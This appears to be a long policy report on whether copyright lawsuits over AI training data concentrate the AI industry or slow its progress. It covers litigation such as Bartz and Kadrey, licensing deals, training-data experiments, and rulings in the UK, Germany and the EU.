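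Ross's explanation for its closure is plausible, but the company had a reason to blame its opponent. Many start-ups fail without being sued, and nobody knows how long Ross would otherwise have lasted. It might also have avoided the dispute by writing its training questions from free judicial opinions. Ross built only a search tool, so its closure did not remove a possible frontier developer.

### Which companies copyright owners sue

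A rough sorting of 19 of the better-known defendants by size shows mostly large companies, whereas we would expect many small ones if the lawsuits were driving out small competitors. The published counts of defendants are not broken down by size.

| Kind of company | Defendants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers and their largest backers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | 7 |
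| Other large companies | ByteDance, Databricks, Roblox, Salesforce, Snap | 5 |
| Specialist AI companies | Midjourney, MiniMax, Perplexity, Stability AI, Suno, Udio | 6 |
| Small start-ups | Ross | 1 |

Twelve of the 19 companies are large by any standard, and several of the specialists have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Large companies would probably make up an even greater share if we counted suits instead of companies, because copyright owners sue the same large developers repeatedly. OpenAI alone faces more than a dozen joined cases. The list leans towards companies the press writes about, so it may leave out some obscure defendants.

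Plaintiffs have a financial reason to sue large companies. If a start-up copied a thousand registered books and a court awarded the usual minimum of $750 for each, the plaintiffs would win $750,000, much less than a contested case costs. The suit behind EFF's August brief fits this pattern. Authors sued over language models from the start-up MosaicML in March 2024, the year after the software company Databricks bought it for $1.3 billion.

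This protects a small developer only while it stays small. The record labels sued Suno in June 2024, about a month after it announced raising $125 million. A start-up may therefore become worth suing just as it becomes able to challenge a larger company, and investors can anticipate this.

The docket also omits harm that happens without a suit. A founder who abandons a product after a threatening letter never becomes a defendant, and neither does one whose investors withdraw. Carrier's interviewees described both happening in digital music. The docket is therefore good evidence that copyright owners are not mainly suing small companies, but it is a poor measure of how many they deter.

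### Whether a new developer can avoid the cost

So far, litigation over books has cost an established developer far more than it would cost a careful newcomer. Unlike Anthropic, a developer that starts today has no pirated library to pay for, and under *Bartz* it can buy and scan its books. At $20 each, 500,000 books would cost $10 million. Anthropic paid about $1.5 billion for a slightly smaller number of pirated books.

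Carrier and Slater reply that a ban on shadow libraries would force every entrant to scan millions of books, which only the largest companies could afford. Seven million books, roughly the number of files Anthropic downloaded, would cost $140 million at the same price. A university group could not pay that. A well-funded start-up might, but it would still have far fewer books than Google.

The cost would be much higher if courts decided that training needs a licence. At the HarperCollins price, 500,000 books would cost $2.5 billion, 250 times as much as buying and scanning them. Publishers would surely discount an order of that size, but they would have little reason to license most of their catalogue for the $20 a book that buying and scanning costs. The strength of the concentration argument therefore depends heavily on how the courts rule, and so far the rulings on language models have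 left developers the cheaper option of buying and scanning.

Small developers rely on shared collections of web pages, above all Common Crawl, because they cannot copy the web themselves. A Mozilla study cited by EFF found that at least 64 per cent of the large language models published from 2019 to 2023 used Common Crawl. The archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes, nearly all of it written by third parties. EFF fears a rule that would limit fair use to developers that had lawfully acquired every copy in their training data. A small company would then have to check pages that someone else collected a decade ago. Alsup did not adopt such a rule even for pirated books.

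#### Openly licensed data

An entrant can also train on works that need no special permission, such as US books published before 1931, federal government documents, and text or code whose owners have released it under an open licence. Lawsuits do little to raise the cost of this material as long as developers follow the licence terms. An entrant can use it to enter the market if the resulting models are good enough for its customers.

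Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe open datasets as a competitive baseline, because a publisher cannot charge much for text when a free substitute exists. But their examples include Common Crawl and LAION, a dataset of images paired with captions, and both contain or link to many protected works. If a court held that training on such works requires a licence, developers would need more licences while losing some of their free alternatives, so licence prices could rise sharply.

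### Data compared with computing power

Most companies could not build a frontier model even if the data were free. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats computing power, data and technical talent as already highly concentrated. A company that cannot obtain enough chips is shut out whether or not copyright holders sue it.

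Few companies can afford the chips needed to train frontier models, so data does not decide who can enter the market today. Carrier and Slater do not claim that it does, and concede that access to data is only one of many considerations. A more defensible claim is that an expensive licensing rule would exclude some of those few companies.

A textbook model of competition shows how many companies might survive. Suppose *n* companies sell identical AI services with negligible running costs, and each chooses how much to sell given what the others sell. Each company's earnings before fixed costs are then a constant divided by (*n* + 1)². If that constant is $72 billion and a frontier model costs $1 billion to build, seven companies can survive, each earning $1.125 billion. With eight, each would earn about $0.89 billion, too little to cover the cost of its model.

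| Added cost of training data for each company | Companies that can survive |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| $10 million to buy and scan books | 7 |
| Royalty of 3 per cent of revenue | 7 |
| Lump sum of $1.5 billion | 4 |
| $2.5 billion in licences | 3 |

The dollar figures are invented, and real AI services differ from one another and are expensive to run, but the pattern should hold more widely. An added cost excludes almost no one if it is small compared with the price of chips, but it can remove half the market if it exceeds that price. A royalty does little harm because a company pays it only out of what it earns.

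The model also assumes that everybody pays. If incumbents trained for free before the law was clear and later entrants must buy licences, only the entrants bear the extra cost. Incumbents bear it when they have to pay for past copying and newcomers can buy cheap second-hand books. Both could happen at once for different kinds of data.

Data costs matter more for developers below the frontier. The computing cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen quickly, so a company can now train a useful small model for less than it would pay in even modest licence fees. A strict licensing rule might therefore reduce competition among companies that build specialised models without changing the number of frontier developers.

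### The advantages incumbents keep if copying is free

A finding of fair use would not give small developers an equal start either. Currier (2025), a copyright blogger, replied to EFF that excusing large technology companies from licensing "unjustly advantages these deep pocketed corporations". Free data is also worth most to the companies that can do most with it. If two developers may copy the same web pages for free, the one with a hundred times as many chips can train a larger model on them and serve far more customers.

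Developers would also keep their private data if training were fair use. Google would still have YouTube, and OpenAI its users' conversations. The Department of Justice itself observes in a footnote that publishers could go on selling access to paywalled and live material. Large developers would presumably buy most of that access. Newcomers would also have less of the public web to train on than earlier developers did, because many websites now restrict AI crawlers.

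These advantages do not make licensing a good way to limit large companies. Google would have YouTube whether or not developers needed licences for the public web, and requiring those licences would add another resource that a newcomer might lack. Free copying is therefore better for small developers, unless the licence charges a royalty or exempts small companies. Many authors would still argue that they deserve payment even if it makes the industry more concentrated.

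EFF prefers to address concentration through stronger antitrust law. That would cover chips, exclusive deals and private data, while copyright law can only affect access to protected works.

### Economic models of data markets

Carrier and Slater expect a licensing rule to concentrate both sides of the market, because large companies also own many of the works. Universal Music Group owns the publishing rights to more than five million songs, and Getty claims 625 million items in its collection. They cite the law professor Xiyin Tang, who predicts a "bilateral oligopolistic market", in which a few large owners sell to a few large AI companies. This forecast is based on who owns copyrights today, not on a formal model.

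Dai and colleagues do have a formal model, in which the dominant AI company sets its terms first and creators then decide how much effort to put into their work. The company underpays creators, so licence fees are too low, whereas the concentration argument depends on fees being high enough to keep competitors out.

Both could be right, because a dominant company can negotiate better terms than a newcomer. A publisher might accept a low fee from the only large buyer and ask more of a start-up with an uncertain future. But Dai and colleagues assume a buyer with market power from the start, so their model can show how such a buyer affects creators, but not whether licensing created its power or whether a competitor could enter.

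The proposed intermediary could also affect entry, because it would charge the AI company a fixed amount plus an amount that rises with creators' effort. The fixed charge excludes nobody in a model with one AI company, but in a market with entrants it would burden a small developer much as a lump sum does, unless the intermediary based it on the developer's size.

In a second version of the model, which follows the market over time, people rely more on AI for writing as it improves, so their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". If they are right, varied text from before chatbots became common should grow more valuable. Companies that copied a lot of it early would then have an advantage that lawsuits did not create, although a licensing rule could make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

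Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also note that many companies can use the same data without using it up. They cite work by the economists Jones and Tonetti showing that this produces increasing returns to scale. A developer with 500 million users can spread the cost of an archive over all of them, while a start-up that needs the same archive may have only 50,000. This supports the claim that data costs weigh more on small companies when an archive's price doesn't depend on the buyer's size.

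How much that matters depends on what the archive adds to the finished model. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas propose that economists treat data as a separate input to production, alongside capital, labour and technology. They do not give an equation for combining these inputs, because nobody has measured how readily developers can substitute computing power for data. If synthetic text made with more computing power can replace most licensed text, owners cannot charge much and entrants can avoid the fee. If it cannot, lacking a licence could keep out even a well-funded company. Existing economic models do not settle which is closer to the truth.

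### Evidence that would show an effect

A convincing study would count the companies that train their own large models each year, measure their market shares, and show that copyright suits increased concentration. A rise in concentration alone would prove little, because frontier models were also becoming more expensive to build as the number of suits grew.

Lerner's cloud computing study suggests one way to separate these causes. Researchers could compare start-ups in the United States with those in Japan, where a law in force since 2019 permits most copying for AI training, before and after the main American rulings. They could also compare American companies that depend on copyrighted works, such as music generators, with companies that need similar chips but train on scientific data. If funding or entry fell only among the companies exposed to copyright suits, the suits would be the most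 likely explanation. Researchers could then interview founders and investors to learn how many had abandoned a product because of a legal threat.

Some of the data for such a study exists. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, covering funding, partnerships and litigation, to map the links between about 9,700 organisations. A researcher could use the dates to see which links changed after a suit. But the search began from 36 established model providers and relied on public announcements, so it is least likely to include start-ups that gave up before launching. The researcher would also need to combine the map with data on computing costs and a comparison group.

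As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether copyright lawsuits over AI training concentrate the industry. Predictions of concentration can be wrong, as critics' predictions about the tobacco escrow laws apparently were.

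## How developers changed their data, and whether training slowed

Some of the lawsuits' effects on training data are documented. Since 2023 the largest developers have bought books, paid publishers, filtered their models' outputs and trained on more text generated by other models. Legal risk explains some of these changes much better than others, and dates and internal documents help show which ones.

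### Buying books and leaving the shadow libraries

Anthropic's move from pirated to purchased books is the best-documented case of a developer changing its data because of copyright law. According to Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, the company downloaded millions of pirated books in 2021 and 2022, then became "not so gung ho about" training on them, "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way of getting books. Turvey asked a couple of large publishers about licences, let the talks lapse and had the company buy printed copies in bulk.

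Andrea Bartz and the other authors did not sue Anthropic until August 2024. By then, authors had sued OpenAI and Meta over pirated books, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics. So Anthropic changed its conduct before any author sued it, as companies do when they comply with a rule in advance. But it kept the pirated files, which later cost it $1.5 billion.

Authors sued Meta in July 2023, but the pending suit evidently did not stop it from using pirated books, since their later filings in *Kadrey* describe Meta downloading tens of terabytes in 2024 through Anna's Archive, a site that gathers several shadow libraries. OpenAI deleted its collection of allegedly pirated books in 2022, before any author had sued, though fear of a suit may have prompted the deletion.

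Since the *Bartz* settlement, every American developer has had a strong reason to avoid shadow libraries. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they all do, because developers seldom name their sources. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been more open, listing the shadow library Anna's Archive as a source in its paper on a model for images and text (Hwang and Levine 2025, *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*).

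### Licences with single owners

Developers have also paid for content, usually through private deals with one large owner at a time. The first four sums in the table come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the last.

| Owner and developer | Year | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | 2024 | $60 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher, and OpenAI | 2024 | $16 million a year |
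| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | more than $250 million over five years |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 a book, half of it for the author |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |

Litigation explains only part of this spending. The photo agency Shutterstock began supplying OpenAI in 2021, before any of the suits. The Associated Press signed with OpenAI in July 2023, within weeks of the first authors' suits and five months before the *Times* sued. The deals also give developers things a fair use ruling would not, such as paywalled archives, a live feed of articles and permission to show users long extracts.

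Still, the threat of a lawsuit must raise what developers will pay for a licence. The *Times* sued OpenAI after the two failed to agree terms, and seventeen months later it sold a licence to Amazon. Amazon had good reason to pay rather than risk being sued as well.

Little of the licensing money reaches the people who wrote the text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas checked 24 large deals for payments to the original creators and found them in only seven. Journalists at *Le Monde* get a quarter of its licensing revenue, a share they won through their union.

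### Filters on what models repeat

Anthropic's agreement with music publishers shows that a lawsuit can create an enforceable duty without a ruling on fair use. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in October 2023 because Claude gave users lyrics from the publishers' songs. In January 2025 the judge approved an agreement under which Anthropic must keep its existing filters, apply them to new models, and investigate when the publishers report that a filter has failed. Anthropic gave up little, since it already had the filters and could continue training. In March 2025 the judge refused to stop it from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued.

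The agreement covers one developer, but the rulings give the others a reason to filter too, because Alsup counted Anthropic's filters in its favour. Developers would want some filtering anyway, because a chatbot that recites its training data can leak private information and is a worse product.

Researchers are also working on filters with firmer guarantees. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) proposes reducing copying by limiting how far a model may depart, token by token, from the choices of a "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. Because the safe model was not trained on protected novels, it is unlikely to continue a passage from one of them word for word.

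### Synthetic and commissioned text

Copyright suits probably had much less to do with the spread of synthetic data, which is text generated by one model and used to train another. Developers were running short of human text anyway. Hwang and Levine cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training will use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032.

Using synthetic text also may not protect developers from copyright claims. A developer that uses a model to rewrite a pirated textbook has still copied the textbook. The rewriting model may itself have been trained on copyrighted works, and courts have not settled what rights apply to its output.

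Developers also pay people to write new training material, mainly because the material they want doesn't exist yet. Mercor, which recruits experts for this work, had annualized revenue of $450 million, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. That is about nine times what OpenAI pays News Corp each year.

Some restraint comes from statutes or from companies' own policies. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that, to comply with the EU's AI Act, the company Engineering filtered copyrighted material out of its model's web data and let copyright owners opt out of future training. In early 2022, months before programmers sued GitHub, DeepMind excluded some code from the training data for its coding model AlphaCode because of the code's licence.

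### What a model loses without protected works

Changes like these could slow AI development only if models get noticeably worse without the missing text. Researchers test this by training similar models on different collections of text and comparing their scores. All the published experiments described here used models far smaller than frontier models.

#### The Norwegian experiment

Norwegian publishers complained to their government in 2023 that developers were using their books and newspapers. The culture ministry wanted to design a compensation scheme, so it asked the National Library to measure how much those works help a language model. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting experiment. The library already had digital copies of almost every Norwegian book and about 85 per cent of the country's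 newspapers, and the rights holders agreed to the research.

The team assembled a base collection of 40 billion words without the publishers' books and newspapers, and an extended collection of 82 billion words with them. It trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each and tested them on 28 Norwegian tasks, including translation, summaries and quizzes. Because the base collection still contained ordinary web pages, many of them presumably under copyright, the experiment measured the value of the publishers' works rather than of all copyrighted text.

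The model trained on the extended collection scored 6.73 per cent higher on average than the one trained on the base collection. To find out which works helped, the team trained the base model further on one kind of text at a time.

| Text added to the base model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52 per cent |
| Newspapers | +6.37 per cent |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51 per cent |
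| Non-fiction books | +3.22 per cent |
| Fiction | −1.40 per cent |

These partial results slightly overstate the benefit of the added text, because the base model did not get the extra training. Even so, adding fiction lowered the average score. But few of the tasks rewarded good storytelling, so the tests may have missed what novels teach. The model with extra fiction did write more varied prose.

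The gain almost disappeared when the team started from the weights of Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English. One explanation is that the model had already been trained on so much text that adding more made little difference. Another is that its training data included similar protected works, in which case the result is little evidence of how well a model would do without them. De la Rosa and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations because Mistral does not publish its training data.

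After seeing the results, some newspaper owners disputed the terms on which the library could share models trained on their work. The team removed about a billion words from the training data and trained new models, which performed about as well as the originals.

#### Models trained only on open text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Common Pile v0.1* and left out all unlicensed text. They collected eight terabytes from 30 kinds of source, including research papers, computer code, court decisions, old books and transcripts of more than a million videos. Every work had to be out of copyright or under a licence that lets anybody use, change and share it for any purpose. They rejected some large collections because of "license laundering", in which someone who does not own a work reposts it under a free licence. They also left out text generated by models trained on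 unlicensed works.

Kandpal and colleagues first trained identical small models on equal amounts of text from several collections. The model trained on their collection of open text did best on questions about science and scholarship. It did worse on most other tests than a model trained on filtered web pages, and much worse on tests of everyday common sense. The researchers suggest that their collection lacks enough personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport. If so, the text the model most lacked is the hardest kind to license, because millions of people each own a little of it.

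They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The first was trained on one trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training compute on more than half the tests, with an especially clear lead in coding. The second was trained on two trillion tokens and performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2.

Those rival models dated from 2023 and early 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer Chinese model of similar size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored higher on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach even two trillion tokens. At this scale, openly licensed text seems to be nearly as good as unlicensed text, token for token, but there is far less of it.

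Developers have since trained other small models on the collection. TinyComma, the safe model in *Anchored Decoding*, has 1.8 billion weights and did better than other open models of about its size.

#### Obeying websites that refuse crawlers

A developer could also collect every page except those whose owners object. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed text from every site that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut their collection by 8 per cent. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with and without the removed pages.

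A model trained without pages from sites that had refused crawlers averaged 42.8 on ten general tests, and one trained with those pages averaged 42.5, so the removal did no measurable harm. When 1,158 news publishers were removed as well, the average was 42.6. News facts remained in the data because other sites had reported or republished them. The filtered data also contained passages from the *New York Times*, which had refused the crawlers.

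Without the blocked pages, the models did worse in some narrower areas. They were less accurate on facts from tables and lists, easier to mislead with false claims, and weaker in medicine. When Fan and colleagues put the blocked medical sites back late in a longer training run, the score on one test of biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0.

Most of the remaining 92 per cent was probably still under copyright, because a website that does not block crawlers has not thereby granted a licence. The experiment shows that developers could respect objections in early 2025 without losing much, but a rule that required permission for every page would remove far more text.

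*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) also found a small loss in a specialised field. Its model, which learned to draw findings from research articles, was 1.2 percentage points less accurate when trained on only the 1,431 permissively licensed articles instead of all 2,657. This restriction removed nearly half the articles, so the loss may have come from having fewer examples rather than from their licences.

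#### What Meta learned about books

In the *Kadrey* case, Meta told the court that, according to its expert, a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06 per cent, which was no more than noise. But *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that documents from discovery showed Meta's own researchers had tried adding LibGen books to Llama's training data and had measured gains of a few per cent on standard tests.

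Both findings can be true, since one more novel adds almost nothing to a model already trained on thousands, while the whole library still helps. Meta had an obvious interest in stressing the first point, because it was arguing that it owed the authors no licence fee. But if its staff had thought the library worthless, they would hardly have taken the trouble to get the books, and the question would not have reached Zuckerberg.

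### The argument that lawsuits could act as a brake

Some writers think copyright could slow frontier AI as a whole. Hwang and Levine make the case as opponents of the suits. Hwang is general counsel of the newsletter company Substack, and Levine is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They call the suits an "existential threat" to American developers and want Congress or the courts to declare training lawful. Somebody who would welcome a slowdown could accept their reasoning and draw the opposite conclusion. Set out in steps, it needs three premises:

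1. Frontier models depend on protected works that nothing else can replace.
2. Courts will withhold those works, by forbidding their use or by requiring licences that no developer can obtain.
3. The rulings will bind every frontier developer.
4. Frontier training will therefore slow down.

#### Whether the data is irreplaceable

The experiments support a weaker claim than Hwang and Levine's statement that products like ChatGPT and Claude "simply cannot be created" without copying on this scale. Books or news alone seem to add little to a general model in English. Losing the open web would be far more serious, because openly licensed text would then have to supply tens of trillions of tokens.

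In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They found that better data had reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The gains from data came from wider scrapes of the web and cleverer filtering. Both rely on copying pages without asking permission, so copyright lawsuits could threaten such gains. Patel and Han used small models, though, and think careful filtering may matter less for large ones.

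Models also gain ability from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining on text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A developer that lost access to some text could put more effort into reinforcement learning.

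#### Whether courts would withhold it

This premise is the weakest. The two rulings on language models let developers train, and a developer can still buy and scan books. If appeals courts reverse those rulings, judges can award money instead of forbidding the use, as the Supreme Court suggested in the freelance writers' case. Judge Chhabria expected developers to bargain with copyright holders if they lost. He wrote that if protected works are as necessary as the companies say, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders".

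Hwang and Levine agree with Sag that licensing on this scale is impossible, even for the richest companies. They are right about web pages, which have millions of owners. But a legal rule that nobody could follow would put great pressure on Congress to create a compulsory licence or an exemption, so such a ban might not last long.

#### Whether every developer would be bound

Hwang and Levine themselves reject the third premise. They fear the suits because American rulings would hold back American companies while Chinese companies kept training, and because American developers might move their training to countries with looser laws. On their account, the suits would change who leads but might slow the frontier as a whole only a little. The burden would also be uneven within the United States, since Google and Meta can train on what their users post.

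#### A delay or a slower pace

Even if all three premises held, losing a body of text once would mainly delay progress rather than slow it. Suppose a developer's effective computing, counting both more chips and better methods, grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the loss multiplies the computing needed to reach a given ability by *L*. The developer then reaches that ability log *L* / log *g* years late. If *g* is 4 and *L* is 2, the delay is six months, after which progress continues at its old rate.

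Under the formula, a slowdown would last only if *L* kept rising, which could happen if each new model required fresh human writing and owners withheld more of it every year. A lasting slowdown could also happen if no amount of computing made up for the missing text, in which case the formula would not apply.

Payments can also delay training if the money would otherwise have bought chips. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres and a commitment to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Its $1.5 billion settlement is just under 2 per cent of that $80 billion total. If the whole settlement had come out of that budget, the delay would have been about five days by the same formula. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, so its annual fee to Reddit equals less than six hours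 of that spending.

A verdict near the maximum would have been different, because the $72 billion that the *Bartz* class could in theory have won is almost as much as Anthropic's two commitments combined.

### The pace of progress since the suits began

Capabilities kept rising quickly while the number of US suits tripled between June 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a rise of about 16 points a year.

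The index had already sped up before then. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in a late November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, that its slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and then stayed about constant. The doubling came a year after the first suits by authors. OpenAI's models accounted for the 2024 acceleration. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, within months of the company's agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion.

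Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capabilities, driven by reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, so reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the acceleration.

#### Measures of pretraining

A shortage of text would show up more directly in pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models at the end of this stage in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and training is designed to lower it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for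 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token was rising by about 2 per cent a year and is now rising by about 17 per cent.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This would account for both the slow years before 2026 and the jump that followed. It is a better explanation for the slow years than the copyright lawsuits, which were spreading at the time.

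The figures are also limited as evidence about copyright because OpenAI measured loss on code from its own software. If a developer dropped novels or local news from its training data and its model became worse at them, that would be hard to tell from these figures.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If better methods account for most of the improvement, a shortage of text restricts a smaller part of it. But estimates of algorithmic progress often include better data selection, which Patel and Han found so valuable, so the effects of better methods and better data are hard to separate. Pachocki, by contrast, stresses that modern AI still draws its intelligence from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

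Kaplan and Pachocki published these figures as part of a debate about deliberately slowing AI. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits to loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic replied that developers held back in pretraining would get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the time to find better training methods. A shortage of text caused by copyright would give developers the same incentives. The shortage would also end when they paid the copyright owners, whether or not anyone had learned to monitor the models.

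#### Why steady progress does not prove that the suits had no effect

The trend in AI progress does not by itself show whether the lawsuits slowed it, because it does not show how fast AI would have improved without them. Suppose effective compute grew fourfold a year, but would have grown 4.4-fold if developers had spent nothing on lawyers, licences and replacement data. After three years without those expenses, they would have had a third more compute. A chart of actual progress would show no kink, because it would record only the steady fourfold growth.

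The lawsuits may also have weakened models in areas that few benchmarks measure. A model could get worse at fiction, or at a language with few speakers, while its coding and mathematics scores kept rising. In music, litigation led Suno to replace its disputed models, but nobody has published a measure of how long this delayed the company.

No court has yet stopped a frontier developer from using a large class of works. The record since 2023 shows that AI progress can continue despite legal uncertainty, some licence fees and one very large settlement. It cannot show how developers would cope if an appeals court ruled that they need permission to train on the open web. The closest test would be a developer's own records of how long its lawyers delayed the use of a dataset and how the model scored without it. Such records can be hard to obtain. Meta's LibGen experiments, for example, became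 public only because authors had sued.

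## Who can escape or overrule the courts

A developer can escape a copyright ruling by copying works in another country, and a government can overrule one by changing the law. Hwang and Levine fear that strict American rulings would push developers to train abroad. The US government has taken OpenAI's side in the largest pending case.

### Copying in one country and selling in another

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law covers copying inside its own borders. The Berne Convention gives a novelist protection in nearly every country, but each country chooses its own exceptions. Suppose a developer downloads a novel in Virginia, trains a model on it in Osaka and sells the resulting chatbot in Berlin. US law covers the download, Japanese law covers the training, and German law covers what the chatbot shows users in Berlin.

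If a developer copies its data in Virginia and trains its model in Osaka, a US court could do little about the training. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit held that the Copyright Act does not reach infringement that happens entirely abroad. But the copy in Virginia was made in the US, and the copyright owner may be able to claim profits that the developer later earns from it overseas. To escape US law completely, the developer would have to collect its data abroad as well.

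*Getty Images v. Stability AI* shows how much it can matter where a model is trained. Getty sued in London in January 2023, accusing Stability AI of training its image generator on millions of Getty's photographs. English law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so Getty had a promising claim if the training had happened in England. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that any of the training took place there.

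Getty fell back on a rule about imports, under which a company can be liable for bringing a copy into Britain if making that copy there would have infringed copyright. The judge accepted that an "article" under this rule could be intangible, like a model, but found that this model held no copies of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about its watermark. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in the week of the 2026 hearing that Getty was asking the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable. Even if Getty wins, no English court will have decided whether training in England infringes. Getty is also suing in California, where it can still challenge the training itself.

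A week after the London ruling, the Munich court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case over lyrics by nine German artists. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the court found that OpenAI infringed in two ways, through the lyrics its models had memorised and through ChatGPT's answers. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply, because training a model that can reproduce the lyrics goes beyond analysing them. GEMA's claim concerned the finished model and its answers, so OpenAI could not defeat it simply by showing that the training took place abroad.

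Courts in London and Munich disagree about whether a model's weights contain the works it memorised, and the answer determines how useful it is to train abroad. If the weights do contain them, a developer that installs the model on a German server makes new copies in Germany. Otherwise, the developer can train wherever the law is most permissive and import the model. US law also bars importing infringing copies, so American judges could face the same question about a model trained in Japan.

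*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, disputes the Munich court's reasoning. It argues that memorisation is an unintended error and that copying lawfully accessible data to train a model is still text and data mining. The argument works better for training than for answers, because a user who receives the whole lyric has it whether or not the developer meant to supply it.

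### *Like Company v. Google*

The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of this question for all 27 member states. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, sued Google in Budapest over the Gemini chatbot. It alleges that Google trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024. The Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court of Justice has since held a hearing (European IP Helpdesk, 2026).

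On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the court's adviser on the case, proposed answers that do not bind the judges. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises them. Szpunar would dismiss the questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained on these articles, and the right that EU law gives press publishers covers only the "online use" of their publications, and training is not online use. He added for completeness that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that developers still may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries.

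Szpunar was less generous about chatbots that look up an article and build an answer from it. Publishers own their wording but not the news, so a chatbot may report the facts. It can infringe if it bypassed a barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer keeps so much of the article's recognisable expression that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has taken no credible steps to prevent it.

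If the judges agree, European law would produce results similar to those of the American rulings on language models. Developers could train, but not on pirated libraries, and retrieving current news would carry more risk. The judgment would also bind national courts across the EU that face similar questions, whereas no US ruling on training yet binds courts nationwide. Hannes Snellman expects the judgment in 2027.

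The case may be a poor basis for such a general rule. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, urged the court to be cautious because the facts supplied by the Budapest court are unclear. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The most important is that publishers can bargain with Google, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. A publisher that depends on Google Search for its readers may not dare to refuse Google, whatever rights it holds.

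Courts must also decide when a chatbot's answer takes place inside the EU. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* describes two possible tests: whether a service is aimed at people in a country, or whether people there can access it. Recent EU legislation tends to use the first, narrower test, but Szpunar suggested in an earlier case about online television that access might be enough. Most large chatbots would meet both tests, while a small foreign service with a few European visitors might meet only the second.

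### Exceptions in Japan, Singapore and the EU

A developer choosing where to train would compare national exceptions. The table summarises four of them.

| Place | Commercial training | Can an owner refuse? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed if the purpose is not for anyone to enjoy the works, and it does not unreasonably harm owners | No general right to opt out | No express requirement of lawful access |
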